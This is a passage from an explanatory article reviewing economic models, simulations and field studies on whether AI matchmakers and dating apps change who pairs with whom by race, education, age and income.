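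The example also ignores competition, since a hundred women could all pick the same man. It assumes that the groups are the same size and that everyone gives their own group the same bonus. In a real city, a member of a small minority may have to choose between one candidate from their own group and fifty from outside it.

### Does a larger pool change the mix?

AI matchmakers may also search far more people than any user could. Whether that changes sorting depends on how common exceptionally good fits are. The next table extends the invented example to larger pools. Each row uses a bonus that gives 75% when the pool has one candidate from each group.

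| How fit varies | 1 candidate per group | 10 per group | 100 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel curve | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Normal bell curve | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| Heavy-tailed curve | 75% | 60% | 53% |

If candidates' scores follow a Gumbel distribution, increasing each group from ten candidates to a hundred raises the best candidate's average score by the same amount in both groups. The gap between the two groups' best candidates varies as much as before, so the odds that the best candidate overall comes from a given group stay the same.

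If fit follows a normal curve, exceptional fits are rarer. In a large pool, the best candidates from the two groups are almost equally good, so the bonus for Ruth's own group usually determines which one ranks first. As the pool grows, the share of matches from her own group approaches 100%.

With a heavy-tailed curve (here a Fréchet curve with shape 2), a few people fit Ruth far better than anybody else does. In a large pool, the best of them is usually so far ahead that a small bonus makes no difference. He is about equally likely to come from either group, so the share approaches 50%.

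Nobody is likely to find out soon which curve is right, because few people date enough strangers to learn how good their best possible match would be. The claim that a bigger pool naturally mixes or divides society therefore rests on an assumption that is very hard to test. The table also applies only to fit that the matchmaker can detect, and if it can't detect any, a pool of a million is no better than a pool of ten.

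### Meeting costs or preferences?

Researchers have tried to estimate how much sorting would remain if nothing restricted who could meet whom. *Assessing racial and educational segmentation in large marriage markets* (Ciscato, 2023) fitted a two-sided model with the same kind of logistic choice to American relationships surveyed between 2009 and 2013.

| New couples | Observed | Random pairing | No meeting costs | No gains from the match |
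|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same race | 77.5% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 73.1% |
| Same education | 36.8% | 24.0% | 28.3% | 32.0% |

Without meeting costs, the share of same-race couples would fall almost to the level expected under random matching. The share of couples with the same education would fall only about two-thirds of the way, so some of the sorting by education seems to come from what partners gain by being alike.

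Ciscato used break-ups to distinguish the two causes. If couples of the same race gained more from being together, they should separate less often. His estimate of that gain was close to zero, so in his model nearly all of the racial pattern comes from the difficulty of starting a relationship.

That cost includes more than distance or lack of time. If Ruth rarely replies to Black men but would be just as happy with one once they were together, her reluctance counts as a meeting cost in the model. An AI matchmaker that introduced her to more Black men would not remove that reluctance.

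Marginal Revolution's *Sentences to ponder* (2026) quotes a working paper by Benjamin Goldman, Jamie Gracie and Sonya Porter on how exposure to other groups affects marriage. Exposure increased marriage between people from high-income and low-income families but had no detectable effect on marriage between Black and white Americans. In their model, residential segregation accounts for more than a third of marital sorting by class and less than 5% of it by race.

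The two findings are compatible if the main barrier between races arises after people are within reach of each other. In that case, a matchmaker that widened its users' circles would probably mix classes more than races. But where people live is only one influence on whom they meet, and a personal introduction from a trusted service might work better than living on the same street.

### Effects on people who never use the matchmaker

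Every couple that forms takes two people out of the pool for everyone else, including people who have never heard of the matchmaking service. Suppose a town has 100 single men and 100 single women, and half of each group are graduates. If nobody cared about education and they all paired at random, about 50 of the 100 couples would be either two graduates or two non-graduates.

Now a matchmaker pairs 30 graduate men with 30 graduate women. That leaves 20 graduates and 50 non-graduates of each sex. For a graduate who doesn't use the service, the chance of ending up with another graduate falls from 50% to 20 in 70, or about 29%. A non-graduate's chance of ending up with another non-graduate rises from 50% to 71%.

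Among the 70 couples outside the service, about 41 will have the same education, compared with the 35 expected from an unchanged pool. Adding the service's 30 couples gives about 71 in the whole town. A study of only the matchmaker's users would therefore miss about six of the 21 additional similar couples.

People also respond to changes in the pool, which can make a pattern sustain itself. Burdett and Coles call this a sorting externality. In the earlier example, desirable people hold out for each other if they meet another desirable single more than once every two years. Suppose 20% of new singles are desirable and everyone meets two singles a year.

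If desirable people accept anyone, they leave the pool as quickly as everybody else and remain 20% of it. Each of them then meets another desirable person 0.4 times a year, too rarely to make waiting worthwhile, so they go on accepting anyone. If they accept only each other, they stay single longer and grow to a third of the pool. Each then meets another about 0.67 times a year, often enough to make waiting worthwhile. The same people with the same preferences can therefore settle into either no sorting or complete sorting. Desirable people prefer complete sorting, while the others prefer none.

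A popular AI matchmaking service could therefore shift a market from one pattern to the other by advising its users to be more selective for a few years, and the new pattern might last after the advice stopped. The model assumes that people live forever and never divorce, so it shows only that this could happen.

When people are free to leave a partner, matches can also hurt those left behind. *From Preference to Reciprocity*, whose simulated daters appeared earlier, includes a small proof of this. In each of two couples, one person rates their partner 0.60 and the other rates theirs 0.99. The two less satisfied people meet, rate each other 0.65 and leave their partners. Each of them gains 0.05, while the two they leave lose partners they rated 0.99. The average rating across couples falls from 0.795 to 0.65. An agent that found Ruth a slightly better partner would count the new match as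 a success, as would the new partner's agent.

### How mild preferences can produce strong separation

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known example of individual choices producing a pattern that nobody wanted. His *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) simulated members of two groups choosing where to live. In a typical version, each person occupies a square on a board, is content if at least half of the neighbours belong to the same group, and moves otherwise.

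Each move changes two neighbourhoods. If a white family leaves a street where it was outnumbered, the remaining white families have one fewer neighbour of their own race. One of them may now be outnumbered and move too, which can lead to further moves. American Scientist (2013) reports that families who would be happy with an even mix end up in places where about 80% of their neighbours are of their own race.

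Strong separation between groups in who couples with whom doesn't prove that people have strong preferences. An earlier report, *Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1969), had already addressed how much a segregated pattern can reveal about what individuals want.

Schelling's mechanism applies more directly to choosing a dating service than to choosing a spouse, because most people marry one partner, not a mix of neighbours. Suppose a city has two services, each half Black and half white, and users are content as long as they aren't outnumbered. If a few white users happen to leave the first for the second, white users become a minority on the first and Black users a minority on the second. Both minorities then have a reason to switch, and each switch makes the imbalance worse. Each service may then introduce people without regard to race and still produce few interracial couples.

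A model can show that this is possible, but not that it happened. The notebook page *The Schelling Model (2012)* calls the model "extremely beautiful" but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America really began.

### Two simulations of whole markets

The theories above simplify people drastically, so some researchers simulate markets with more detailed characters. *From Preference to Reciprocity* placed its language-model daters in a Chinese marriage market of 50 men and 50 women, with ages, incomes, education and housing based on a 2015 population survey. The daters saw up to 25 candidates at a time and learned from rejections who was likely to accept them. They could leave a partner for a better one until the relationship became permanent, which had a 5% chance of happening each period.

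The researchers compared this with Gale and Shapley's procedure, which needs everyone's complete rankings in advance. They measured mutual welfare, the average rating out of 100 that partners gave each other.

| Method | Mutual welfare | Pairs who would rather be together |
|---|---|---|
| Gale–Shapley | 54.87 | 0 |
| Local search, random choice among better candidates | 55.24 | 38.00 |
| Local search, highest-rated candidate first | 55.92 | 17.58 |
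| Local search, also learning who will accept | 56.01 | 16.28 |

Searching with limited information did slightly better on average than a perfectly informed central procedure, by about one point in 100. This can happen because Gale and Shapley's procedure is designed to produce stable matches. It avoids leaving any pair who would rather be together, even when that lowers the average rating. Learning who would accept contributed less than a tenth of a point.

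In a further experiment, more relevant to AI matchmakers, the researchers gave one man at a time the lessons an agent had learned in earlier simulations, much as an experienced matchmaker might. Of the 50 men, 11 did better, 26 did the same and 13 did worse. When all the men got the lessons at once, average welfare barely changed, from 55.84 to 55.71. A man who knows whom to approach can still be rejected, and his rivals now know whom to approach too.

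These results come from a single invented population of 100 people. The language model's ratings served both as the daters' preferences and as the measure of how well they did, so a mistake in the ratings would not show up in the result. The preferences came from the researchers' prompts. The main comparison covers welfare, stability and the balance between men and women, but not how closely partners resembled each other, so it doesn't show whether agents like these would increase sorting.

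An older simulation does address sorting. Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021), in *An Agent-Based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms to Decrease Racial Homogamy*, simulated a society with a dating platform and tested changes to the platform meant to increase long-term interracial relationships. Many previously proposed changes had only limited effects, and how well any change worked depended on what the researchers assumed about the surrounding society. The changes that worked tended to conflict with the platform's commercial interests.

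That dependence on assumptions is also the simulation's main weakness. The researchers had to decide how strongly the simulated people prefer their own race, how they meet offline, and whether experience changes their minds. A different choice could make a useless intervention look effective. They offer the model as a way to decide which changes are worth testing on real users.

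## Experiments on what daters are shown

A dating company can test the assumptions behind a simulation on real people. It changes one feature for some users, leaves it alone for the rest, and compares who pairs with whom.

### Telling users who likes them

On a typical app, Ruth can't tell whether Sam has already liked her profile. To find out, she has to like his, and if nothing happens she may feel rejected. So she has a reason to skip men who seem out of her reach, even if she would prefer them. Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets*, analysed an experiment that removed this uncertainty.

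In 2016 a large North American dating platform picked 100,000 people who had joined within the past week and divided them at random into two equal groups. A month later it gave one group a feature that it normally sold. For 30 days, people in this group saw a heart on the profile of anyone who had already liked them. The other group got only a friendly email.

Yoo and colleagues studied the 15,805 heterosexual users who were active that month and viewed profiles one at a time in the mobile app. They counted a match when the user started a conversation and both people sent at least two messages. Matches with people who had already liked the user rose from 0.25 to 0.28 per man and from 0.32 to 0.41 per woman. *So, Who Likes You?*, an earlier paper on the same experiment by Bapna and colleagues, reports that matches rose 11.5% for men and 14.4% for women.

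The heart also changed who matched with whom.

| Matches with people who had already liked the user | Without the heart | With the heart |
|---|---|---|
| Average age gap | 4.1 years | 4.5 years |
| Average gap in schooling | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| Different race | 57% | 61% |
| Different body type | 57% | 63% |
| Average gap in desirability (0 to 2) | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Couples became less alike in everything except desirability, which Yoo and colleagues measured by how many people had messaged each user in the first month. They divided men and women into thirds, so a gap of 2 means someone in the top third matched with someone in the bottom third.

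The changes are small, and only the one in age has strong statistical support. If the heart had no effect, each of the other four would turn up by chance between one time in 20 and one time in 40. The figures for schooling come from fewer than 1,000 couples, because most users left that question blank. Matches with people who hadn't already liked the user showed no consistent change.

This seems to have happened because the heart made people bolder. The share of more desirable women who had liked them that men messaged rose from about 17% without the heart to about 23% with it. For women the figure rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. Users who don't know whether someone is interested may take a similar age or education as a hint that the person would say yes, and the heart makes that hint unnecessary. Desirability works differently because most people want the same partners. Once users can see who would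 accept them, they have less reason to settle for someone less popular than they are.

### How much of the sorting comes from friction

Yoo and colleagues also built a model to separate what users want from what deters them from pursuing it. The heart makes this possible because it removes the risk in liking someone but doesn't make that person more appealing. They then used Gale and Shapley's procedure to pair the men and women in the experiment, first with the estimated deterrents to liking and messaging and then without them. These are the results when men propose.

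| Simulated couples | With friction | Without friction | Share of sorting put down to friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age gap | 3.95 years | 4.61 years | 14% |
| Average gap in schooling | 1.28 years | 1.69 years | 24% |
| Different race | 43% | 58% | 26% |

The shares in the last column are relative to the gap without friction, not to random pairing. For age, the share is the difference between the two gaps (0.66 years) divided by the gap without friction (4.61 years).

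If sorting is measured against random pairing, friction would account for practically all of the racial sorting, rather than 26% of it. Based on the users who stated their race, random pairing would put people of different races together in about 57% of couples, and the simulation without friction already reaches that level. This fits Ciscato's estimate that most racial sorting among American couples comes from the difficulty of starting a relationship. For age, the share explained by friction would fall to about 8%, because random couples would be nearly 12 years apart (if ages follow a bell curve).

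The result for race doesn't hold when women propose, however. In that simulation, friction raises the share of interracial couples from 55% to 63%. Real users of both sexes make the first move, and it's hard to say which simulation describes them better.

Yoo and colleagues report that the heart reduced the effect of friction on sorting by 74% for age, 88% for schooling and 92% for race. These figures cover only simulated matches with people who had already liked the user, and they are percentages of the sorting due to friction, not of all sorting. Among those couples, the heart widened the average age gap by about five months, from 4.05 to 4.46 years, which is 74% of the way to the 4.61 years expected without friction.

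The paper's introduction attributes 88% of sorting on desirability to friction, but its results section attributes only 12% to it. Neither figure makes much sense, because removing friction made the simulated couples more alike in desirability.

An AI matchmaker that privately checks with both people before telling either of them would remove the fear of rejection more completely than the heart does. On this evidence, it might mix ages and levels of schooling a little more while sorting people more closely by popularity. But fewer than 1% of the platform's users took part in the experiment, and after the first week the heart no longer had a detectable effect on likes and had a weaker effect on messages. If everyone had the feature, people might also become more careful about whom they liked, which Yoo and colleagues did not have the data to simulate.

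### What happens when a profile turns 35

IBJ is a Japanese marriage agency whose members pay substantial fees, prove their age and income with official documents, and search with the help of a consultant. Its services produced engagements equivalent to about 3.4% of Japanese marriages in 2024. A member applies to meet someone, and if the other person accepts, they have a formal first meeting. If both want to continue, they start trial dating, during which they can also see other people. The next stages are exclusive dating and a proposal. Unlike most dating apps, IBJ records every stage.

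Otani (2026) used these records in *Happy Birthday?* to study the effect of the age shown on a profile. When a woman turns 35, her profile changes from 34 to 35 overnight, while her job, income, education and photographs stay the same, so any sudden change in how men respond to her is probably due to the age shown. Otani compared the same members over roughly three months before and three months after their birthdays, leaving out the ten days or so around the birthday.

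When Yuki turns 35, she disappears from the searches of men who set an upper limit of 34 and appears in those of men who set a lower limit of 35. Up to the age of 30, a birthday adds a woman to more men's searches than it removes her from. From 31 onwards, each birthday brings a net loss, which is largest at 36, at 8.3%. For men, the net losses begin five years later.

Even so, women in their thirties did not generally receive fewer applications after a birthday, and many received slightly more, but the mix of men who applied changed. Among men whose age limits included the woman both before and after she turned 35, those older than her sent about 0.5 more applications every ten days, and those younger sent about 0.1 fewer. Otani's data can't show whether older men prefer a woman closer to their own age or simply see her more often when they sort the list by age.

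Fewer of these applications led to marriage. Among women who received applications from men, Otani found that accepted proposals fell at nine of the ten ages from 31 to 40, by more than 10% at five of them and by about 22% at 35. Among men who received applications from women, accepted proposals fell at only three of the ten ages. The decline for women occurred at the first-meeting stage, where meetings per application fell by about 17%. Couples who did meet were as likely to continue as before.

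The 22% is probably too high. Members are most active when they have just joined, and the comparison of proposals doesn't adjust for time on the platform. Otani did adjust for it when estimating how many applications led to trial dating, and there the fall for women aged 31 to 40 was about 4%. However, time on the platform should affect men too, and their proposals didn't fall in the same way. Among individual ages, only the falls at 35 and 36 are clearly distinguishable from chance. A birthday in her thirties probably reduces a woman's chance of marriage through IBJ, but it is uncertain by how much.

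It may also change whom she marries. Otani calculates that if the displayed age had stayed the same, women in their thirties would have had 12.9% more proposals in the three months after their birthdays, and younger men would have accounted for 21.9% of proposals instead of 17.1%. This calculation has the same weaknesses as the comparison it is based on.

### A third more people than the limits allow

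About 99% of the search settings that IBJ members save include an age range, while 77% of women's settings and only 10% of men's include income. Otani compared all active members of the opposite sex with those whose stated age limits included a given user. The full group was 33.9% larger for women and 32.5% larger for men, so age limits rule out about one in four of the people who appear to be available.

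Those limits may understate the problem, because Otani used the widest range a member called acceptable, and most members' saved searches were narrower. But dropping the limits would not produce a third more marriages, because a man who says he wants a wife under 35 is unlikely to apply to women of 42 as often as to women of 32, even if he sees them all.

An AI interviewer could ask a man who had set an age limit whether he would turn down a woman two weeks past her 35th birthday. If he wouldn't, the program could treat his limit as a rough preference, which would soften the effect of a birthday. But a program that turned "mid-thirties at most" into a fixed cut-off would recreate that effect for people who had never set a filter.

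### Asking about children first

People learn about each other gradually, so sorting on some traits may begin later than on others. Inoue, Ishihata and Otani (2026), in *Marital Sorting on Pre-Marital Preferences for Household Behavior*, looked for this pattern in IBJ's records. They used answers that members gave before meeting their partners, which matters because spouses may come to agree after the wedding.

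Among 6,592 couples who got engaged in 2024, age was by far the strongest basis for sorting. The wish for children came second of twelve traits, ahead of education and slightly ahead of height, income and weight. One possible reason is that a couple can split the housework in many ways but can have a child only if both agree. Someone who badly wants children therefore has a lot to lose by marrying someone who doesn't.

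Inoue and colleagues found clear sorting by age and income from the first application. Sorting by the wish for children and by previous marriage became clear only at trial dating. (The paper's abstract gives the next stage, exclusive dating.) People may still consider the wish for children when they apply. The estimate for applications was also positive, but too imprecise to rule out zero. The method resets its scale at each stage, so it can't show whether sorting grew stronger from one stage to the next.

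An AI matchmaker could ask about children in its first interview and use the answer before anyone meets. No experiment has yet tested the effects of this, but the IBJ data allow some guesses.

If couples who disagree about children would separate anyway, asking about children first would mostly save them time, and the marriages would look much the same. But asking first could also weaken sorting by income. Suppose a matchmaker choosing between two men for a woman who wants children would normally pick the higher earner, but now puts the wish for children first and uses income only to break ties. It then picks the lower earner only when he wants children and the other man doesn't. If 70% of men want children regardless of income, roughly the share among IBJ's engaged members, this happens 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time. The higher earner's share of introductions therefore falls from 100% to 79%.

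The assumption about income is realistic for IBJ, where income and wanting children were almost unrelated among engaged members. But older members were much less likely to want children, and men who wanted them tended to get engaged to younger women. A matchmaker that asked about children first could therefore exclude many women over 40 without using an age filter.

An early answer may also be a poor guide to what a member will later want. Even among members who got engaged, 22% of women and 26% of men stated no preference about children. Some of them may have made up their minds because of the person they met. A program that treats "not sure" as a no can prevent a meeting that would have led someone to decide.

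### Ranking people to get more matches

The designs discussed so far change what users know about each other. A service also decides whom they see, usually with a particular goal. For *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022) worked with an American app that showed each user three to nine profiles a day. The goal was to produce as many matches as possible, where a match meant only that two people had liked each other.

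Rios and colleagues' algorithm is a reciprocal recommender that also considers how likely both people are to log in and how many matches they have had recently. Using a change in the app's rules as a natural experiment, the researchers found that each additional recent match made a user at least 3% less likely to like the next profile. The algorithm picks the profiles that should produce the most matches over today and tomorrow combined, because a like given today may not become a match until the other person logs in.

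They tested it in Houston for a week in August 2020, while Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth kept the company's own algorithm.

| Houston | Week before | Week of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles shown | 27,796 | 27,337 |
| Profiles of people who had already liked the viewer | 2,929 | 3,942 |
| Likes | 11,083 | 10,091 |
| Matches | 704 | 890 |

Total matches in the other two cities barely changed, going from 2,014 to 2,004. After adjusting for trends in those cities, Rios and colleagues estimate that the algorithm raised matches in Houston by about 27%. A second test in Austin also succeeded. The Houston experiment was small, covering one city for one week, but no other large market on the app had even half of Houston's increase that week. The algorithm could choose only 38% of the profiles, because the company's existing rules determined the rest.

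With the new algorithm, Houston's users gave 9% fewer likes and got 26% more matches. The company's previous algorithm had favored profiles that users would like, whether or not the other person was likely to return the interest. The new one showed users more people who had already liked them or probably would. Most likes on a dating app are not returned, so this is an improvement for anyone who wants a date.

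Its effect on sorting is unknown, because Rios and colleagues don't report how alike the matched couples were. There is some reason to expect more sorting on traits that everyone wants. The ten men and ten women from earlier all want the richest partner they can get. If a service shows each woman the man she would like best, all ten women see the same man, and nine are disappointed. If everyone would accept a partner of their own income rank, the service can make ten matches by showing each woman the man of the same rank. This sorts the whole group by income, even if the service was designed only to produce more matches.

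The heart experiment is partly comparable because it also drew users towards people who had already liked them, and those couples became more alike in desirability. But users in Houston couldn't see who had liked them, so they had no new reason to be bold, and the greater mixing by age and schooling might not occur there.

A company could also aim to spread attention more evenly. Otani cites a field experiment on online dating by Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2023), who used two-sided matching to reduce inequality in whom a service recommends. More equal exposure doesn't necessarily lead to more mixed couples. In the example of the ten men and ten women, if the service shows each woman only the man of her own income rank, every man is seen by exactly one woman, but any couples that form are completely sorted by income.

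### From matches to marriages

Most matches end long before marriage. In 2024 the average IBJ member sent or received well over 100 applications and had about a one in ten chance of getting engaged through the platform, or more than 1,000 applications per engagement. The ratio is presumably higher on ordinary apps, where likes are free. A design that makes early matches more mixed could have no effect on marriages if the additional mixed couples are the first to break up.

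The gap can be wide for race. In the heart experiment, when users matched without the heart with people who had already liked them, 57% of the matches were interracial. Among the recently married Americans studied by Hwang and colleagues, about 12% had a spouse of another race. The two groups differ in many ways, so not all of the difference arises between the first messages and the wedding, but an exchange of four messages is clearly a poor predictor of whom someone will marry.

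Platform users aren't a cross-section of the country either. Three-quarters of the users in the heart experiment were men. IBJ's couples are older and better educated than other Japanese couples, although after adjusting for this, Inoue and colleagues found that sorting by age and education was broadly similar to the national pattern.

Who joins a platform can matter more than anything the platform does afterwards. An experiment inside Ditto, the campus matchmaker, might find that its program mixes rich and poor students well. But every couple would still consist of two people from a university or college, and the experiment could not measure the effect of drawing members only from campuses, because everyone in it had already joined.

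A platform's records also don't show what its users would have done without it. Rios and colleagues' algorithm might introduce two people in Houston who have different degrees. If they would otherwise have met at work, the algorithm changed only how they met. If each would otherwise have married a colleague with the same degree as their own, it reduced sorting by education.

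## What online dating did to who marries whom

Online dating is the nearest precedent for AI matchmaking. It also changed how strangers find each other, and it is old enough for its effects to appear in marriage statistics. A platform's own records can't show whom its users would otherwise have married, so researchers have compared couples who met online with couples who met offline, places where dating apps caught on with places where they didn't, and newlyweds before and after online dating spread.

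### Couples who met online

Thomas (2019), in *Online Exogamy Reconsidered*, used national surveys from 2009 and 2017 that asked American couples how they met. He adjusted for the diversity of each couple's area, since people in a mixed city have more chances to marry across racial lines however they meet. Couples who met online were more likely than other couples to differ in race, religion and whether they had a college degree, but they were closer in age. They were no more or less likely to differ in politics or in how educated their mothers were.

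Some of this may reflect who dates online, since people who are happy to marry outside their own group may also be more willing to look for a partner among strangers. But Thomas points out that the internet could still matter, because two such people might never have met offline.

Thomas also explains why a larger pool of potential partners could either mix people or divide them. Suppose a Black accountant wants to marry another Black accountant. In a small town he will probably have to give up one of these wishes, while a large website may have several women who meet both. But people who meet online can also get to know each other before their families have an opinion, which may protect a mixed relationship when it is most fragile. Thomas estimates that meeting online directly caused only a small part of the recent change in how diverse American couples are.

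The pattern differs between countries. According to Hwang and colleagues, a 2016 study by the economist Soohyung Lee found that a South Korean dating platform reduced sorting by occupation and by where people lived, but increased sorting by education.

### Where Tinder caught on

Hwang and colleagues asked whether marriages changed more in American states where a particular platform became popular. Platforms don't publish user numbers by state, so the researchers measured popularity by Google searches per resident for each platform's name. They compared these figures with the marriages in their American Community Survey sample.

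The method removes permanent differences between states and anything that changed equally across the country. For example, if interracial marriage had risen by the same amount everywhere, the estimate of Tinder's effect would not include any of that rise. The researchers also adjusted for each state's racial mix, education levels, balance of men and women, and racial attitudes, measured by an online test.

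The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, when a platform's popularity rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much popularity typically varied between states and years.

| Platform | Same-race marriages | Same-education marriages |
|---|---|---|
| Tinder | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| eHarmony | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Match.com | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Zoosk | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Coffee Meets Bagel | 0.0 | −0.4 |

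In the education column, only the figure for Coffee Meets Bagel is clearly different from zero. The other six platforms had no clear effect on either outcome.

Same-race marriages fell by about 3 points in the sample between 2008 and 2018, and Hwang and colleagues describe Tinder's estimated effect of 0.9 points as nearly 30% of that decline. The comparison is loose because the estimate is for a one-standard-deviation rise in Tinder's popularity, and the actual rise may have been larger or smaller. The method also excludes changes that were the same in every state, so it can't really show how much Tinder changed the country as a whole.

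The Tinder result passes several checks. Before Tinder's launch, same-race marriage followed the same trend in the states where the app later became most popular as in other states. The estimate is the same when the sample covers only the years around the launch. It is larger for people born after 1980 and for people with internet access at home, who were presumably more likely to use the app.

Even so, the evidence is not strong. When all eleven platforms are included in the calculation, a result like Tinder's would occur by chance 5–10% of the time, although it looks stronger when Tinder is considered alone. Hwang and colleagues estimated 22 effects, covering two outcomes for each platform, and about two would look this convincing by chance. Five did, so one or two of the smaller ones may well be flukes.

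Coffee Meets Bagel is the most likely. In Hwang and colleagues' own survey, only 5% of online daters had ever used it, and almost none of their serious relationships had started there. An app that small seems unlikely to have changed 0.4% of a state's marriages, but the survey covered only Black and white Americans, so it would miss an app popular with Asian Americans. Tinder was much bigger. About a quarter of respondents' serious relationships had begun on dating platforms, and Tinder accounted for a fifth of those.

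The estimated effect on education is small but imprecise. For Tinder, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 1.2 points, so an effect as large as the one on race could easily have gone undetected.

Filters explain only part of the difference between platforms. Tinder has no race filter, while Match.com and Zoosk do, which fits the results. But eHarmony also offers a race filter to paying users, and its popularity was associated with fewer same-race marriages. The platforms may also have attracted different people or suggested partners differently.

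### Race filters where few people live

The survey shows the effects of filters in more detail. In early 2022, Hwang and colleagues asked 1,986 Black and white Americans born between 1971 and 1991 about up to five serious relationships each. They could then compare the partners a person had met online with those the same person had met offline. This comparison accounts for the possibility that online daters are more open-minded than other people.

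Of those who had dated online, 59% had filtered by age, 23% by race and 15% by education. Black respondents and people who strongly preferred a partner of their own race were more likely to use the race filter.

In densely populated states, partners people met online were about 9 percentage points less likely to share their race than partners they met offline. But meeting online made no difference for people whose preference for their own race was well above average, whether or not they used a filter.

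In sparsely populated states, people who had used the filter were about 28 percentage points more likely to share a race with partners they met online than with partners they met offline. The effect came mainly from those who strongly preferred their own race. People with the same preference who didn't use the filter showed no such pattern.

A Black woman in Montana who wants to marry a Black man will rarely meet one at work or through friends, and on a dating app she could swipe through hundreds of white men before seeing a Black man. A race filter would show her the few Black men within reach. A woman with the same preference in New Jersey would meet plenty of Black men anyway, so the filter would add little.

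An AI matchmaker that asked her about race, or guessed her preference from her replies, would have the same effect as a race filter without her setting one. That could help her, but it would still raise the number of same-race couples in Montana.

The numbers behind this result are small. Only 402 respondents had at least two serious relationships to compare, and 195 of them had met partners in sparsely populated states. Respondents also reported only whether they had ever used a race filter, not whether they had used it to find a particular partner or which races they had selected, so some who used one may have been looking for someone of a different race.

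### Desktop sites and phone apps

Ershov and colleagues studied counties instead of states and measured online dating by recorded use instead of Google searches. For the desktop websites of 2002 to 2013, they had the browsing records of tens of thousands of households a year. For the phone apps of 2017 to 2023, they had records from people who were paid to share their app use, but left out 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. They then looked at marriages in each county a year later.

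Simply comparing counties would be misleading, because a county full of single people will have heavy app use and few married couples even if the apps do nothing. Ershov and colleagues therefore used an *instrument*, a source of variation in app use that should have no other connection to local marriages. Their instrument was dating activity in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. When people in those counties join an app, local people can see the new profiles, which makes the app more useful to them, so more of them join. The estimate uses only the variation in local app use that comes from this effect.

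The method works only if whatever drives app use in nearby counties doesn't also affect marriages in the county being studied. This is debatable because a factory closure could change both dating and marriage across a whole region. When the researchers replaced the nearby counties with random ones, the effects disappeared. This makes it more likely that nearby counties predict local app use, but it can't rule out a shared cause.

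These are the estimated effects of a 1% increase in dating sessions in an average county. The education figure comes from applying the paper's conversion method to its underlying estimate.

| Outcome a year later | Desktop sites | Phone apps |
|---|---|---|
| New marriages | No clear change | −0.40% |
| Divorces | +0.50% | −0.33% |
| Share of couples with the same education | About −0.07% | No clear change |
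| Share of couples of the same race | No clear change | +0.064% |

Desktop dating sites seem to have reduced sorting by education mainly because more women married men less educated than themselves. In both periods, heavier use of online dating was also associated with fewer couples in which both partners worked.

Ershov and colleagues explain the fall in marriages with a model of search. On a phone, looking at one more profile takes almost no effort, so users hold out for someone better and fewer pairs like each other. By contrast, heavier use of apps aimed at gay and bisexual users went with slightly more marriages. These users had few ways to meet partners before, so a bigger pool probably helped them more than it made them keep looking. Hwang and colleagues, however, found no change in marriage rates as online dating became more popular.

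### Why the two studies disagree about race

One study linked Tinder's popularity to fewer same-race marriages, while the other, which measured something different, found that phone apps raised the share of same-race couples.

| | State study (Hwang) | County study (Ershov) |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | Newlyweds | All married couples |
| Years | 2008–2018 | 2017–2023 for phone apps |
| Platforms | Eleven, separately | All combined |
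| Measure of popularity | Google searches | Recorded use |

Combining the platforms hides differences between them. If all eleven became one standard deviation more popular at once, Hwang and colleagues' estimates would add up to a fall of about 0.5 points in same-race marriages, little more than half the effect of Tinder alone. Combining them would make an effect harder to find, but it wouldn't turn a fall into a rise.

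The difference in years may matter more, because the two studies barely overlap in time and people used different apps in 2022 than in 2014. Hinge and Bumble, which both offer race filters, had grown by then. Early Tinder may have brought different kinds of people together, and later apps may have helped them find partners like themselves again.

But the county estimate also looks too large. An increase of 0.064% for every 1% more sessions means that 10% more sessions would raise the same-race share of all married couples by almost 0.6 points within a year. Roughly 3% of American married couples are newlyweds. Even if all of them married someone of the same race, the share among all couples would rise by only about 0.4 points. Divorces and moves between counties could add to that rise, and heavy use in one year may partly reflect heavy use in earlier years, but the estimate still seems large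 for the effect of one year's app use.

The instrument is probably the cause. Without it, the estimated effect on race is about a fortieth as large and can't be distinguished from zero. Researchers usually want an instrument to score at least 10 on a standard test of strength, and this one scores about 2. Weak instruments can produce greatly exaggerated results, and Ershov and colleagues warn readers about this problem. The same caution applies to their finding on education, where the score is about 3.

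The better evidence suggests that Tinder slightly increased interracial marriage among newlyweds up to 2018. Nobody really knows what effect the apps of the 2020s have had.

### A country that hardly changed

If online dating had transformed who marries whom, national statistics should show it. In *Marriage Market Sorting in the U.S.*, Cheremukhin, Restrepo-Echavarria and Tutino (2024) used a model of targeted search to look for such a change.

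In this model, people sort potential partners into types, such as graduates in their thirties with high incomes, and decide how to divide their attention between the types. Approaching people at random takes no effort. Concentrating on one type does, because someone has to work out who belongs to it. The effort a person makes is

the sum over all types of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *p*₀),

where *p* is the chance that the person approaches a given type and *p*₀ is the chance if they approached people at random. Each unit of effort has a cost, *θ*. People weigh this cost against what they expect to gain, which depends both on how much they would like the match and on how likely the other person is to be looking for someone like them.

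When two types are equally common, the best choice is to approach them in the ratio

e^((v₁ − v₂)/θ) to 1,

where v₁ and v₂ are the expected gains from approaching each type. Suppose a graduate expects a gain of 2 from approaching another graduate and 1 from approaching a non-graduate. If θ is 1, about 73% of her approaches go to graduates. If θ falls to a third, the figure is 95%. If θ triples, it is 58%, not far from random.

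When ten men and ten women could all see each other and had vertical preferences, with everyone wanting the richest partner available, they ended up paired by income rank. The same preferences produce more mixed couples in the targeted-search model, where each person can approach only one other at a time and can't be sure of finding the right one. Everyone has some reason to try for the rich and to hedge in case that fails, so some poorer people match with richer ones. Horizontal preferences produce the strongest sorting in this model, because people who want different partners can concentrate on their own type without much competition.

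Cheremukhin and colleagues fitted the model to Americans aged 21 to 40 who were single or had just married. They used five traits: income, education, age, race and "skill", meaning the average wage in a person's occupation. Preferences about race were the most horizontal, and preferences about income and skill were the most vertical.

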